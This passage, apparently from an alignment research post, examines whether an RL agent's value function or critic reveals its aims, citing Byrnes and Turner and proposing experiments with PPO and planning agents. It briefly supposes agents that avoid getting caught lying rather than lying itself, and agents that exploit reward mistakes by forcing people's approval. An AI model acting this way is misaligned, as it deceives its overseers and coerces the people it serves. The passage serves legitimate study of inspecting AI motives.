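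In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Byrnes lists reasons why it would be hard to read an agent's aims from its value function. Many value functions fit the same history of rewards. An agent penalised whenever someone catches it lying could come to dislike lying or to dislike getting caught, and both would produce the same estimates until it had a chance to lie undetected. Training may also give credit to the wrong cause, as when a person becomes superstitious. Values can conflict, and one may suppress another, so an inspector who reads both still won't know which will guide the agent's behaviour. And if the agent learns a new way of understanding the world, the concepts its values refer to may change meaning.

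Labeling activations correctly is also a problem. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI*, Byrnes asks how engineers would know that a set of activations stands for human flourishing and not for a person saying the words "human flourishing". The same difficulty arises with probes and feature labels, but more is at stake here.

A value function can predict reward accurately and still favor harmful plans. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes how training can fit an agent's motives to the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's mistakes. For instance, if people's approval counts as reward, the agent might force people to approve. A value function that correctly predicted a high reward for this plan would pass every test of value error, so an inspector would have to look at which plans it rates highly.

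### The case that agents need not aim at what the critic predicts

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that trained agents do not, in general, try to obtain reward. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the parts of its network that it uses to recognise, pick up and carry rubbish. None of these parts has to represent the reward, and if the trained robot could have only one, it would not necessarily choose the reward over a clean floor.

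The same reasoning applies to the critic. In PPO, the critic's estimates affect how strongly training encourages each action, but the actor never receives them as input. An actor can therefore learn to move right from a critic that assigns high value to the wall, as in the permeable wall example. This is the strongest argument against treating a critic as a list of the agent's motives.

The drug example can support this side too. In the discussion of Herd's essay, one commenter argues that a person's critic would respond strongly to heroin if the person took it, but that the decision not to take it is stored in the actor, as a result of everything the person has experienced. Examining the critic alone would then miss the information an inspector needs. Herd replies that the critic remains in control, apart from errors of generalisation, because it trained the actor and directly evaluates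 the outcomes a person imagines while planning. But an inspector of aims is looking for those errors.

Turner's argument also has limits, since it mainly concerns agents that act without planning, and he expects search to matter. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees with him and argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also now thinks reward-seeking is more likely in language models than he once did, because they already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen thoughts about it.

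Much of the disagreement between Turner and Byrnes disappears once we specify the type of agent. For a PPO agent without search, the agent's design and the CoinRun evidence both support Turner's view. For an agent that compares plans by their estimated values, those values affect its choices by design, so Byrnes's case is much stronger. It is still unclear how much of such an agent's behaviour comes from planning and how much from habits that the value function no longer controls.

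### Evidence that would separate the two views

An experimenter could train a PPO agent, a Q-learning agent and a planning agent on the same levels, then look for new situations where the value function assigns a higher value to one action but the agent's past behaviour suggests another. The permeable wall is one such situation, but a fair test would need hundreds, chosen before anyone sees what the agents do. If the planner's values predicted its choices better than its habits did, that would support inferring its motives from those values. But if habits were the better predictor even for the planner, which is designed to choose actions using its value function, that function would be a poor guide to its aims.

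Editing the values would provide stronger evidence. The experimenter could lower the value of one feature, such as the wall, without changing the policy network or the model that predicts what happens next. A planner that relies on its values should change its plans at once, while the PPO agent should behave as before. Resuming the PPO agent's training with the edited critic would show how quickly and completely the actor comes to follow it. As a control, the experimenter would edit random features by the same amount.

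Neither test would show whether an agent aims for reward itself. To test that, the experimenter has to offer the agent a choice between completing the task without a reward and getting the reward without completing the task. The choice has to be new to the agent, and the agent has to understand both options, or its decision will reflect only what it did in training.
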